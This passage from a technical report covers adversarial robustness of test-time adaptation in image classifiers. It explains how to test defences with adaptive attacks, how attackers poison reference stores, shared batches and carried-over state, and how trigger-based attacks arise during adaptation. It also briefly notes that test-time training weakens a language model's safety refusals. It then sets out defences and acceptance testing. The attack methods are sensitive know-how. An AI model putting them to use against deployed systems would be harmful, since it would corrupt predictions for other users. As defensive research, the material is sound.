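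Random choices in a defense cause a different problem, because a perturbation that fools the system once may fail on the next run. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. Score-based purification starts by adding random noise, and Croce and colleagues averaged 200 runs per attack step to defeat it. When they also fixed all the random choices in contrastive reversal, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness had contributed little.

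Transfer tests perturb images against the static model and then show them to the full system. They are quick, but a default setting in AutoAttack can invalidate them, because it returns the original image whenever the attack fails to fool the static model. SODEF's underlying static network still classified 53.9% of images correctly under attack, so more than half of the images that reached the defence were unperturbed. SODEF appeared to raise accuracy to 60.9%, but accuracy was 52.2% when Croce and colleagues passed on the most damaging perturbation for every image, whether or not it had fooled the static network.

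### A test in order

The following order of tests is based on six recommendations from Croce and colleagues and the lessons from runtime masking and cleansing. It starts with the tests that take the least work.

1. Fix the size limit and what the attacker knows. Assume that the attacker has the weights, the store and the adaptation code, but not the random choices. Then measure the static model under a strong attack, because this is the figure to beat.
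2. Transfer perturbations from the static model, and from other models for the same task. Use attacks that keep raising the loss after the first mistake, and pass on every perturbed image, including the ones that failed.
3. Attack the full system without gradients. Use one method that needs the class scores, such as Square, and one that needs only the label, such as RayS. Run both on the static model too.
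4. Run a gradient attack through the whole system, including the adaptation steps, with several losses and restarts. Croce and colleagues found AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reliable in most cases.
5. If the gradients vanish or don't exist, approximate them with BPDA. Try more than one approximation. Against label consistency, averaging the gradients from the intermediate images worked well.
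6. If the system makes random choices, average over many runs at each step, or fix the choices while testing.
7. Design an attack for this particular defence. For retrieval, aim at the neighbours. For weight updates, attack a set of adapted models.
8. Count an image as correctly classified only if the system survives every attack on it, then compare the result with the figure from step 1 and with the added computing time.

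A test of a defence is faulty if a one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one, as happened in the original tests of label consistency. It is also faulty if an attack that uses knowledge of the defence does less damage than one that ignores it, or if accuracy under attack exceeds accuracy on unperturbed images.

Slow defences make all of this expensive. An attack with 100 steps that averages 20 runs per step on a system 46 times slower than its static model needs the computing time of

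100 × 20 × 46 = 92,000

steps on the static model for each image. A builder may have to test fewer images, but cutting the attack short would bias the result in the defence's favour.

### Test-time defences for CLIP

Even attacks that change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range reduce CLIP's accuracy to almost zero on most datasets. Since 2025, several papers have proposed defences that work at prediction time. Three of them tune the prompt, as in ordinary prompt tuning, but handle the altered copies of the input differently.

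R-TPT (2025) lowers the average entropy of the selected copies' predictions instead of their marginal entropy. Lowering marginal entropy pushes the predictions to agree, which could pull those for good copies towards those for corrupted ones. R-TPT then combines the predictions, giving more weight to copies that seem more reliable.

*SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026) brings the agreement term back but gives each copy a weight. A copy gets a high weight if its prediction barely changes when it is mildly altered again and its features are close to those of the other copies. The final prediction is a weighted average. When an attacker has perturbed the original image, that image's weight drops to nearly zero, so the system relies mostly on the altered copies, in which cropping and similar changes have weakened the perturbation.

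*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) presents A-TPT, which is unrelated to the calibration method of the same name. This A-TPT uses an attention map, which estimates how much each region of the image matters to the prediction. It makes copies of the image in which the important regions are altered lightly and the rest strongly, then favours copies whose attention maps are smooth. Hai and colleagues found that a standard way of computing these maps fails under attack and produces scattered peaks, so they replaced it with a more stable one. A thorough test would also have to attack the new maps, for example by looking for perturbations that give a smooth map centred on the background.

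Test-time counterattacks, or TTC, change the input instead. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, observed that small random noise moves the features of a perturbed image less than those of a clean one. They measure this by

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

where n is the noise and φ stands for CLIP's image features. If τ is below 0.2, the system treats the image as suspicious and changes it within a limit of 4/255 so that its features move as far as possible from where they started.

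Across 16 datasets with an attack limit of 1/255, the counterattack raised accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 61.5% to 59.8%. Averaging predictions over flips and crops gave 33.3% accuracy under attack. With an attack limit of 4/255 and more counterattack steps, accuracy under attack was 20.6%.

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not that the system would alter the image. Xing and colleagues describe how an informed attacker could approximate the counterattack with a single step and compute gradients through it, but they give no accuracy under that attack. An attacker might also try to raise τ above 0.2, because the system then adds only random noise. TTC belongs to the same family as Hedge Defense, which did not improve its static model in the re-tests, so there is reason to be cautious about TTC's figures until someone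 runs an adaptive attack.

Kim and Um ran an attack on SS-TPT that computes gradients through the whole procedure, using BPDA to approximate them where an alteration has no gradient, and averages over ten random draws per step. The table gives accuracy in percent at a perturbation limit of 1/255, with 15 altered copies for methods that use them. Caltech101 contains photographs of objects, and DTD contains textures.

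| Defence | Caltech101, ordinary PGD | Caltech101, attack on SS-TPT | DTD, ordinary PGD | DTD, attack on SS-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over copies | 67.9 | 66.9 | 25.8 | 20.0 |
| TTC | 47.4 | 54.5 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| R-TPT | 69.3 | 66.2 | 27.1 | 18.9 |
| SS-TPT | 81.0 | 69.3 | 34.6 | 22.1 |

SS-TPT lost about 12 points on each dataset. It still scored highest, but the attack was designed only for SS-TPT, so the figures for R-TPT, TTC and plain averaging are not adaptive tests of those methods. TTC even did better against this attack than against ordinary PGD, which suggests that the attack was a poor fit for TTC.

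The remaining 69.3% and 22.1% are also upper bounds, because the attack took only seven steps from one random start. Against some defences, Croce and colleagues used hundreds of steps, several losses or many restarts. Kim and Um acknowledge that corrupted copies could receive high weights if they cluster together and behave consistently, and a longer attack could be designed to produce such copies.

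Most of SS-TPT's advantage comes from weighting the predictions. Across ten datasets under ordinary PGD, a version without the weights scored 40.8%. Using the weights only in the final average raised this to 45.5%, and using them in the prompt update as well raised it to 46.8%.

### Comparison with adversarially trained CLIP models

TeCoA, an adversarially trained version of CLIP, scored 78.3% on Caltech101 and 26.0% on DTD in Kim and Um's comparison. Both scores are higher than SS-TPT's under its adaptive attack. But over eight datasets, TeCoA's accuracy on unperturbed images was 37.1%, compared with 53.0% for SS-TPT with 63 copies. A builder who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer SS-TPT.

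The TeCoA figures may be too favourable. TeCoA's accuracy on Caltech101 was 78.3% both with and without the attack, and its accuracy on satellite images was slightly higher under attack. Xing and colleagues tested a different TeCoA model with the same limit, and the attack lowered its accuracy on Caltech101 from 71.7% to 55.5%. Perhaps the attack in the first comparison was not computed against TeCoA itself.

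Xing and colleagues' own comparison, by contrast, favors TTC. TTC scored 39.2% and their best adversarially trained model scored 28.8%, but the attacker knew everything about that static model and did not know about TTC's counterattack. Neither paper compares the defenses against equally well-informed attackers.

Combining the two approaches brings smaller gains, even under attacks that ignore the adaptation. Adding TTC to TeCoA raised accuracy from 26.5% to 29.1%. On another TeCoA model, with perturbations limited to 4/255, SS-TPT raised accuracy from 11.6% to 18.1%, but a plain average over the copies reached 17.4%.

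If attacks on the input are a serious concern, an adversarially trained network is still the safer starting point, because some protection remains when the adaptation fails. The attacks on runtime masking and cleansing showed this. The builder should add adaptation only if it doesn't lower the static network's accuracy under attack.

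## When an attacker supplies the reference examples

An attacker who chooses some of the data a model adapts to can cause errors on unaltered inputs. The attacker can write to the reference store, place inputs in the same batch as the victim's, or submit inputs that change the weights or statistics a system keeps for later. A system that adapts to one input at a time and then resets is not affected by other people's test inputs, so the attacker can only use the reference store.

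| What the attacker does | Batch adaptation, state kept | Batch adaptation, reset after each batch | Per-input adaptation with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to the reference store | Exposed, if there is a store | Exposed, if there is a store | Exposed, if there is a store |
| Shares a batch with the victim | Exposed | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Sends inputs before the victim does | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

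The table applies to systems whose store is separate from the test inputs. Some systems described earlier fill their store with previous test inputs, so anyone who can submit an image can write to it. Tamim and colleagues' memory, for example, keeps the images in each class that the model classified most confidently. An attacker could try to fill it with images that the model confidently misclassifies. Resetting the weights would not help unless the system also cleared the memory.

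### Writing to the reference store

An attacker may be able to add examples to the store through user uploads, a shared dataset or images collected from the web. To be retrieved, these examples must be close to the victim's input in feature space. This is easy if the features come from a public network such as CLIP and the attacker knows the input in advance, because the attacker can compute its features and store near copies of it with the wrong label. A large store offers little protection, because only the retrieved examples affect the prediction.

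Deliberate errors also do more damage than the accidental ones discussed earlier, because they all move the score in the same direction. With 50 neighbours, a typical dot product of 2.4 and a step size of 1, random errors in 10% of the labels scatter the test input's score by about 0.10. If an attacker instead picks five neighbours of the correct class and changes their labels, the score falls by 5 × 2.4/50 = 0.24.

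An attacker can shift a prediction using only correctly labelled examples, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. For example, if the features barely distinguish wolves from huskies, the attacker can add many huskies near the wolves and push the prediction towards husky.

### How many examples it takes to overturn a vote

For a plain neighbour vote, there is an exact limit on what a given number of poisoned examples can do. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, derive it from the vote count. Suppose the leading label has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b. In the worst case, each example that the attacker changes takes one vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore certain to stay the same if the attacker changes at most

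⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

examples. The brackets mean rounding up, and t is 1 if the leader wins ties and 0 if the runner-up does.

If 35 of the 50 neighbours are wolves and 15 are huskies, replacing ten wolves with huskies ties the vote at 25 each. The prediction therefore stays wolf after up to ten replacements if ties go to wolf, and up to nine if ties go to husky. An attacker needs at least 11 replacements to win outright, by 26 votes to 24.

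An attacker who can only add examples may need more, because each new husky close to the test input pushes out the farthest of the 50 neighbours, which might itself be a husky. Eleven additions are enough if they push out only wolves, and about 15 are enough if the original huskies are spread evenly by distance. Twenty-six always work, because they form a majority by themselves.

Jia and colleagues also analyse a vote among all examples within a fixed radius. A new example doesn't displace an existing one in this vote, so an attacker who can only add huskies needs to add 21 to outvote the 35 wolves. Where the store is sparse, however, a radius may contain only two or three examples, and a few additions would be enough to change the result.

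The radius rule also limits how many test inputs the same poisoned examples can affect. Suppose two inputs have different predicted labels, each leading by five votes, and the attacker can replace three stored examples. Replacing three examples of the leading label near either input reverses its lead. To overturn both predictions, the attacker could place the three new examples where they count against both leading labels, reducing each lead to two. But the attacker would also have to remove at least two examples of the leading label near each input, or four in total, and can remove only three. This argument fails when the number of neighbours is fixed, because one new example can then push out a different neighbour for each of many inputs.

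Jia and colleagues measured the protection by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a method is guaranteed to classify correctly no matter how the attacker makes a given number of changes. When the attacker could change 1,000 of the training images of handwritten digits, the radius vote's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than one earlier method's and 40.8% higher than another's. Both earlier methods train many classifiers on different parts of the data and combine their votes, so one poisoned example can corrupt several votes.

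Their vote used 5,000 neighbours, far more than the systems in this report. With 50 neighbours, even a unanimous vote withstands at most 25 changes. ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class, so a vote among 5,000 neighbours would have to include thousands of images from other classes. Using more neighbours also lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

The guarantee also assumes that the feature network has not been poisoned. CLIP features raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 43.0% when the attacker could change 500 examples, but Jia and colleagues left pre-trained networks out of their main experiments because an attacker may have poisoned those too. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed test input, because an attacker who can perturb the input as well can change which neighbours vote.

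Some cleaning methods compare each example's label with those of nearby examples. A 1972 rule described by Jia and colleagues removes an example if its label differs from the majority among its three nearest neighbours. The rule can catch isolated errors, but an attacker can evade it by placing four examples with the same wrong label close together, because each example's three nearest neighbours then share its label. The rule might also remove genuine examples nearby.

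### Why fine-tuning has no such simple limit

When a system trains on an input's neighbours, counting their labels is no longer enough, because one example can have much more influence than another. Take the two-weight classifier, with a test input (1, 1.2) whose neighbours are (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.2) in class 1 and (0.9, 1.3) in class 0. Both a vote and one gradient step of size 1 put the test input in class 1.

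Suppose the search uses cosine similarity, and an attacker moves the class-0 example to (3, 3.6) without changing its label. The example then points in the same direction as the test input, so the search still returns it, and the vote is still two to one for class 1. But its dot product with the test input is now 7.32, so it contributes −2.59 to the score, which outweighs the 1.10 and 1.33 from the other two examples. The step lowers the test input's score from −0.2 to −0.25, and the adapted model predicts class 0.

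Scaling all features to unit length prevents this particular attack. For a final layer without bias terms, one gradient step then lets each neighbour change the difference between two classes' scores by at most 2η/k in either direction. Replacing e neighbours can change the difference by at most

4eη/k

With 50 neighbours and a step size of 0.5, an attacker needs at least 25 replacements to overturn a lead of 1. This minimum grows with the winner's lead, as it does for a vote, but it also depends on the step size.

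If the system trains for longer with the penalty (λ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² and finds the exact solution, the same bound holds with 1/λ in place of η. The bound is loose when the penalty is weak. With λ = 0.01 and 50 neighbours, it allows one replaced example to change the difference by up to 8, enough to multiply the odds between two classes by about 3,000. A real attack might achieve much less, but the formula doesn't rule out a change that large. If a system updates the whole network, the features also change and the loss isn't convex, so this argument gives no bound.

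There is no direct evidence of how many poisoned examples a fine-tuned final layer withstands. Jia and colleagues studied votes rather than fine-tuning. Hübotter and colleagues and Hardt and Sun measured training on neighbours, but with no attacker tampering with the store. The runtime masking defence used labelled neighbours under attack, but the attacker altered the test input, not the store. For now, a builder should not assume that a fine-tuned layer withstands as many poisoned examples as a vote would.

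### Sharing a batch with the victim

Batch adaptation makes the prediction for one input depend on the others. Batch normalisation alone is enough for this. Suppose one channel of features has mean 0 and variance 1 over the ordinary images in a batch, and the victim's value is 2. An attacker supplies 10 of the 200 images, each with a value of 20. The batch mean rises to 1 and the variance to about 20, so the victim's normalised value falls from 2 to

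(2 − 1)/√20 = 0.22

although nobody has touched the victim's image.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) turned this effect into an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. (They are not the group behind runtime masking and cleansing.) The attacker picks a victim image and a wrong label, then uses gradient steps to change the malicious images until the network, using statistics computed from the whole batch, gives the victim that label. These steps don't account for any weight update the victim's system makes, so the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the system uses. In the main tests, the attacker knew the current weights and could read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

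With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 corrupted ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. With 20, it always succeeded. Corrupted CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack. The success rate was 23% to 26% with 10 malicious images and 83% to 93% with 40.

The attacker can also try to degrade predictions for the whole batch. For a network that adapted only by recomputing its normalisation statistics, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet photographs from 47.8% to 79.0%. A less noticeable version of the attack targets one input while trying to preserve the other predictions. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other inputs by only about two percentage points.

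Malicious images can look ordinary. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with 32 images whose pixel values were each changed by at most 8/255. Wu and colleagues also hid the attack in artificial snow and fog, which would look normal in a stream of bad-weather photographs. With 20 of these images, the attack succeeded in 64% to 84% of trials.

When the attacker could not read the other inputs and used similar training images instead, the attack was weaker but still effective. On photographs with added noise, the success rate with five malicious images fell from 92% to 64% for the network that only recomputed its statistics. With ten malicious images, the rate stayed at 100% for that network and was at least 84% for the two other methods tested. When batches contained ten malicious images on average, not knowing which batch would contain the victim made no difference.

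Wu and colleagues point out that methods such as MEMO avoid this risk because they predict on each input independently. This holds only if the program also keeps the inputs separate. If a server groups several users' images for speed and computes shared normalisation statistics, one user's image could again affect the predictions for the others.

### Poisoning the state that a system keeps

An attacker doesn't have to share a batch with the victim if the system carries its weights or statistics forward from one batch to the next. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked four methods that do this, including the streaming version of Sun and colleagues' rotation method. Their attacker knew which method the system used but had no access to its weights or predictions. For three of the methods, the attacker trained a substitute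 network on similar data and used it to prepare the poisoned images.

Each attack tries to raise the method's own adaptation loss. For the rotation method, the attacker perturbs an image so that the substitute network misjudges its angle at all four rotations. Training on that image then updates the shared layers in a harmful direction. For methods that lower entropy, the attacker makes the predictions as uncertain as possible, which produces large updates. These perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

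The fourth method, DUA, keeps a running average of normalisation statistics. Random noise was enough to disrupt it, and ten noisy images reduced a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on ordinary images from 76.2% to 41.8%. With the rotation method, 100 poisoned images reduced accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images to 27.0%, compared with 61.9% for the static network.

A long period of normal use doesn't protect the system from later poisoning. Adapting to 5,000 ordinary images raised the rotation method's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, but 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points. The damage can fade with further normal use. When DUA received 500 poisoned images followed by 500 ordinary ones, its accuracy on blurred images recovered to 66.2%, above the static network's 58.1%. When the poisoned images came last, it ended at 44.4%. A victim is therefore at the greatest risk soon after the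 attack.

Cong and colleagues distinguish the streaming rotation method from the version that starts from the original weights for every input. This attack can't affect the second version. In their tests, they restored the rotation network after each evaluation image, but to its state after the poisoning, so the damage remained. A reset must return the system to a trusted copy of the original weights and clear everything else it has learned, including normalisation statistics, stored features and the optimiser's running averages.

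Systems that share what they learn can spread the damage further. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) considers devices that each adapt to their own inputs and send their updates to a server, which averages them into a shared model. The attacker controls one device and can't see the other devices' data. The paper reports that poisoned inputs on compromised devices substantially reduce performance across the network. Resetting each device to the latest shared model would restore the poisoned average.

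### How much access the attacker needs

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected that early attacks assumed too much access. An outsider might know a service's original public weights but normally can't see how they have changed since. An outsider also can't read other users' inputs or expect to send every poisoned input before anyone else uses the service. By these standards, the batch attack assumed too much information, and the attack on carried-over state assumed too much control over timing. Wu and colleagues had also tested a weaker attacker without access to the other inputs, and Cong and colleagues had tested one whose poisoned images were mixed with ordinary ones.

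Su and colleagues modified both attacks to fit the stricter rules and designed two stronger ones. Their attacker keeps a local copy of the original network and trains it to imitate the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs. The attacker then uses the copy to make poisoned images whose internal features resemble those of ordinary images, so that the harm extends to other users' inputs. One attack spreads each prediction evenly over the wrong classes. The other makes the network confident in a wrong class and varies the class to avoid an obvious bias.

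The table gives error rates in percent on other users' corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Tent lowers entropy, EATA does the same but skips uncertain inputs, and CoTTA and ROID average their weights over time. The last column covers these four methods and three others.

| Attack | Tent | EATA | CoTTA | ROID | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| Batch attack, modified | 26.0 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 20.1 |
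| Attack on carried-over state, modified | 33.8 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 21.7 |
| Even spread over wrong classes | 73.9 | 29.7 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 36.3 |
| Confident in a wrong class | 54.1 | 45.2 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 35.6 |

The objection is partly right. Under the stricter rules, the earlier attacks did little harm to most methods, and CoTTA and ROID withstood even the new attacks. But the new attacks roughly doubled the average error, and Tent's error nearly quadrupled. Hiding the current weights gave little protection, because attacks made with the attacker's copy were almost as effective. With the confident attack, Tent's error was 54.1% when the attacker used the copy and 56.8% when the attacker used the current weights.

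The static network's error on these images was 43.8%, so on average the attacked systems still did better than no adaptation. The same was true on ImageNet, where the strongest attack raised the average error from 60.3% to 68.0%, below the static network's 82.1%. But on CIFAR-100, the strongest attack raised the average error from 37.8% to 53.7%, above the static network's 46.2%.

### Attacks that wait for a trigger

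*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack that is harder to notice. It is meant to make the model misclassify only inputs that contain a chosen pattern, the trigger, and to leave all other predictions unchanged. The trigger could be a sticker on an object that someone else photographs. Ordinary backdoor attacks poison the training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger, whereas this one creates the response during adaptation.

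The attacker knows the service's original weights, but not its adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. To prepare, the attacker repeatedly divides a private collection of images into three groups. One group receives the trigger, another receives the perturbations that the attacker will later submit, and the rest stay unchanged. The attacker adjusts the perturbations so that the network assigns the triggered images to the target class but keeps its predictions for the unchanged images.

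These two goals conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps. Adding their losses gave an attack that succeeded 37.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore prioritised misclassification and kept each update close to the gradient of its loss, which raised the success rate to 91.0%.

The attack succeeded around 90% of the time in many of the tests, and success rates ranged from 67% to 97% across three datasets, two triggers and five adaptation methods. Without the attacker's images in the batch, at most 3.6% of triggered inputs received the target label. Adapting to each input separately would stop this attack, but resetting after each batch would not, because the attack works within a batch.

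The high success rates depend on the attacker supplying half of every batch. Nguyen and Nguyen took that share from Su and colleagues' experiments, so Su and colleagues' results rest on the same assumption. Average success fell to about 60% when the share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when it was usually near 10%. The 90% figure therefore applies to a service with few other users, or to an attacker with many accounts.

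### Defences and their limits

If a system has to use batches or keep its state, robust normalisation statistics can reduce the influence of malicious inputs. Wu and colleagues mixed the training statistics with those of the batch, giving the training statistics a weight of 0.6. In the example with a victim value of 2, if the training mean and variance were 0 and 1, the mixed mean is 0.4 and the mixed variance is about 8.6. The normalised value rises from 0.22 to 0.55, still far from the 2 that the training statistics alone would give.

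Wu and colleagues also relied solely on training statistics in the last few layers, where the attack had shifted the statistics most. Together, the two changes lowered the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious ImageNet images by about 50 percentage points for a standard network and 40 for an adversarially trained one, with almost no loss of accuracy on corrupted photographs. Without these changes, an adversarially trained network stopped most attacks with eight malicious images, but attacks with 32 succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can overcome their defences by submitting more images.

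*MedBN* (2024) proposes computing the statistics from medians instead of means. In the same example, the ten extreme values would move the median from 0 to about 0.07, compared with 1 for the mean. The paper reports that adding medians to existing methods makes them much more robust. But a median resists extreme values only while they make up less than half of the data. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, which supplies half the batch, succeeded about 80% of the time against this defence.

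Skipping uncertain inputs stops only attackers who submit images that the classifier is uncertain about. EATA uses this kind of filter. In Su and colleagues' tests, its error was 29.7% under the attack that spreads predictions evenly but 45.2% under the one that produces confident predictions. The images in the trigger attack had lower entropy than ordinary images, so such a filter would keep them.

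Averaging the weights over time makes each update less influential. It reduced the trigger attack's success to about 13%, but success rose to about 41% when Nguyen and Nguyen applied blurs, crops and flips to the malicious images. They had not optimised the attack against averaging, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Su and colleagues also list randomly restoring some of the original weights as a promising defence. This partly resets the model, so poisoned updates have less time to accumulate.

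Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, make several altered copies of each input, give more weight to those whose features agree, drop the one that agrees least, and adapt the model to the combined prediction. This improved robustness on three collections of images from different sources and styles, but the attacker prepared the perturbed images in advance on another network and did not account for the defence. The method also measures agreement across a whole batch, so an attacker's images can influence the weights given to copies of other users' images.

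Wu et al. and Cong et al. both found some benefit from adversarial training. In Cong et al.'s tests, it stopped poisoned images from lowering the rotation method's accuracy. But it also reduced accuracy in normal use and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long. Reducing the number of colour levels, compressing the images, and randomly resizing and padding them did not prevent the damage from poisoned images.

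Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that adapting a language model during use can weaken its trained refusals of harmful requests, even if the weights reset after each answer. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that a proposed detector of unsafe adaptation missed cases of this kind.

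## Checks before and during use

Per-input adaptation computes new weights for each input, so unlike a static model, the classifier can make every prediction with weights that nobody has tested. An acceptance test on 10,000 inputs may produce 10,000 sets of adapted weights, and the first input after deployment produces another. The builder therefore has to test the whole procedure that turns an input into a prediction, and the test results are only useful if that procedure stays the same afterwards.

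### Repeatability

An adapted prediction depends on the test input x, the original weights θ, the reference store S and the seed s, which is the number that starts the program's random number generator. In the earlier notation, with S and s written out,

F(x) = f(x; T(θ, R(x, S, s)))

If the system resets after each prediction, and θ, S, s and the settings stay fixed, F is a single function of x, so the same photograph always gets the same answer. F's accuracy on a random sample of inputs then estimates its accuracy on other inputs from the same source, as it would for a static model. But findings about θ alone don't carry over to F. For example, a proof that small perturbations can't change the static model's answer doesn't guarantee the same for the adapted model.

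If the program draws a new seed for every prediction, the same photograph can get different answers. Using one seed for everything prevents this, but an attacker who learns the seed can predict the crops or masks. The program can instead compute the seed from the input and a secret key, so that a photograph always gets the same seed but outsiders can't work it out. Results can still differ slightly, because a graphics card may add numbers in a varying order and a fast approximate search may return slightly different neighbours. These differences matter mostly when two classes are nearly tied. Running the same inputs several times shows how often the answer changes.

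Adding, deleting or relabelling one stored example can change the classifier's answer only for inputs that have that example among their neighbours. After an update to the store, the builder can therefore repeat the search for every acceptance-test input and rerun only those whose neighbours or neighbours' labels have changed. If that is 300 of 10,000 inputs, measured accuracy can change by at most three percentage points. The old test may contain few inputs near the new examples, so the builder should add some. Replacing the feature network can change every input's neighbours, so it requires a full retest.

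If a classifier carries state from one input to the next, its predictions also depend on earlier inputs, so a test run covers only one of an enormous number of possible histories. Running the test inputs in several orders shows some of the variation, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do by choosing the earlier inputs.

### An acceptance test

1. Freeze the weights, the store, the feature network, the software and all settings, and give the combination a version number. Remove copies of test inputs from the store.
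2. Set the pass criteria before running anything. They should include the smallest acceptable net gain and the largest acceptable number of new errors, overall and for each class and group.
3. Run the static and adapted models on the same labelled inputs. Then run the adapted model again with the inputs in a different order and in different batches. If more answers change than in repeated runs under identical conditions, the reset is probably missing something, such as normalisation statistics.
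4. Count the changed predictions in both directions, by class and by group. The groups might be hospitals, camera types or age ranges.
5. Check whether the net gain could be due to chance, and have someone review every new error.
6. Repeat the test on the kinds of distribution shift expected in use, and under adaptive attack if anyone might want to deceive the system.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends testing medical devices on data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. The same precaution makes sense for a reference store. If the store contains one scan of a patient and the test set contains another, the search will probably find the first scan, and the test will overstate how well the system handles new patients.

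### An illustrative result

Suppose that 10,000 test inputs give these results:

| Static model | Adapted model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 260 |
| Right | Wrong | 90 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | 50 |
| Any answer | The same answer | 9,600 |

The net gain is 260 − 90 = 170 correct answers, or 1.7 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether a gain like this could be due to chance. It uses only the inputs on which exactly one model was right, because the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. If adaptation were equally likely to correct an answer and to spoil one, the two counts would usually be similar. The statistic is

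(260 − 90)² / (260 + 90) ≈ 83

If adaptation had no effect on accuracy, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so 83 is strong evidence that adaptation raised accuracy on inputs of this kind. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1.3 to 2.1 points. Both calculations assume independent inputs, so the uncertainty could be much larger if the 10,000 images came from only 500 patients.

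The 90 new errors need separate review because the static model would have answered those inputs correctly. If a new error does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a correction prevents, this system does more harm than the static model despite its higher accuracy. The ratio would be far higher than 2.9 if the new errors were missed tumours and the corrected errors were false alarms.

The new errors may also fall mostly in one class. Suppose a class with 400 test inputs has 60 of the 90 new errors and 10 of the 260 corrections. Accuracy on that class falls by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the remaining 9,600 inputs rises by 2.3 points. Small classes need an exact calculation instead of McNemar's formula. With two corrections and nine new errors, for example, a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 6.5% of the time. Among 100 classes with similar counts, six or seven would show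 such a split even if adaptation had no effect on accuracy. A drop in accuracy based on a few inputs is therefore a reason to collect more data on that class.

For each new error, the reviewer should look at the neighbours or altered copies that the system used. The builder can correct a wrong label, and may need to store more examples if a class is missing. After these changes, the builder needs fresh test inputs, because the old ones were used to choose what to store. The 50 inputs that changed from one wrong label to another don't affect accuracy, but they are worth checking if some wrong answers are more dangerous than others.

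### What to log

To reproduce a prediction later, the system needs to record:

- the input itself, or a secure reference to a stored copy
- the versions of the weights, feature network, store and software, and the type of hardware
- the neighbours' identifiers, labels and distances, in the order in which the system trained on them
- the seed and all adaptation settings
- the static and adapted predictions, with their probabilities
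- which answer the system returned, and why if it did not return the adapted one

The static prediction, made without adaptation, requires one forward pass and shows whether adaptation changed the answer. A list of 50 identifiers takes about 400 bytes, while saving the adapted final layer of an ImageNet classifier would take about 2 megabytes per prediction, so it is usually better to recompute the weights. Recomputing them requires a way to rebuild old versions of the store, for example from a permanent record of every addition, deletion and label change.

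The log should also include the size of the weight change and the adaptation loss before and after the change. These values aren't needed to reproduce the answer, but an unusually large weight change may mean that the input is faulty or the store is damaged.

### Who may write to the store

The program that makes predictions needs only read access to the store. New examples can go into a separate holding area until a second person has checked them and the acceptance test has run on the new version. The FDA's 2024 guidance lists a similar question for manufacturers about which controls prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect a model's performance. Deleting the nearest wolf examples can change a prediction as effectively as adding husky examples.

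The builder should record who supplied each example, so that they can remove everything from a contributor who turns out to be unreliable. The system can also limit how many neighbours come from one contributor. Suppose it uses 50 neighbours, unit-length features and one gradient step of size 0.5 on a final layer without bias terms. By the bound given earlier for replaced examples, five bad neighbours can then change the difference between two classes' scores by at most 0.2. An attacker with many accounts can get around such a limit, so the builder still needs to check the examples.

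### Falling back to the static model

The original weights are always available, so the system can return the static model's answer whenever adaptation fails or looks unreliable. It might do this, for example, when a search times out, when the neighbours are farther away than almost any in the acceptance test, or when the weights change by an unusually large amount. The builder should choose these limits on separate labelled data and run the acceptance test with the limits switched on, because they are part of F. The static model also needs to be good enough to use alone.

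Another option is to send every disagreement between the two models to a person. In the example, that is 400 inputs, or 4%. A reviewer who made no mistakes would correct 310 of the static model's errors, raising accuracy by 3.1 points instead of 1.7. Real reviewers make mistakes, and they would not see the inputs on which both models make the same error.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Once the system is in use, the correct answers may arrive late or never. The adapted model's average confidence is a poor estimate of its accuracy, because adaptation can raise confidence on right and wrong answers alike. A more useful measure is how often the adapted and original models' predictions differ. If they differ on 4% of inputs, the models' accuracies can't differ by more than four percentage points. This limits the possible benefit or harm from adaptation, but doesn't show which has occurred.

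Labelling a random sample of the disagreements does show this. The gain in accuracy equals

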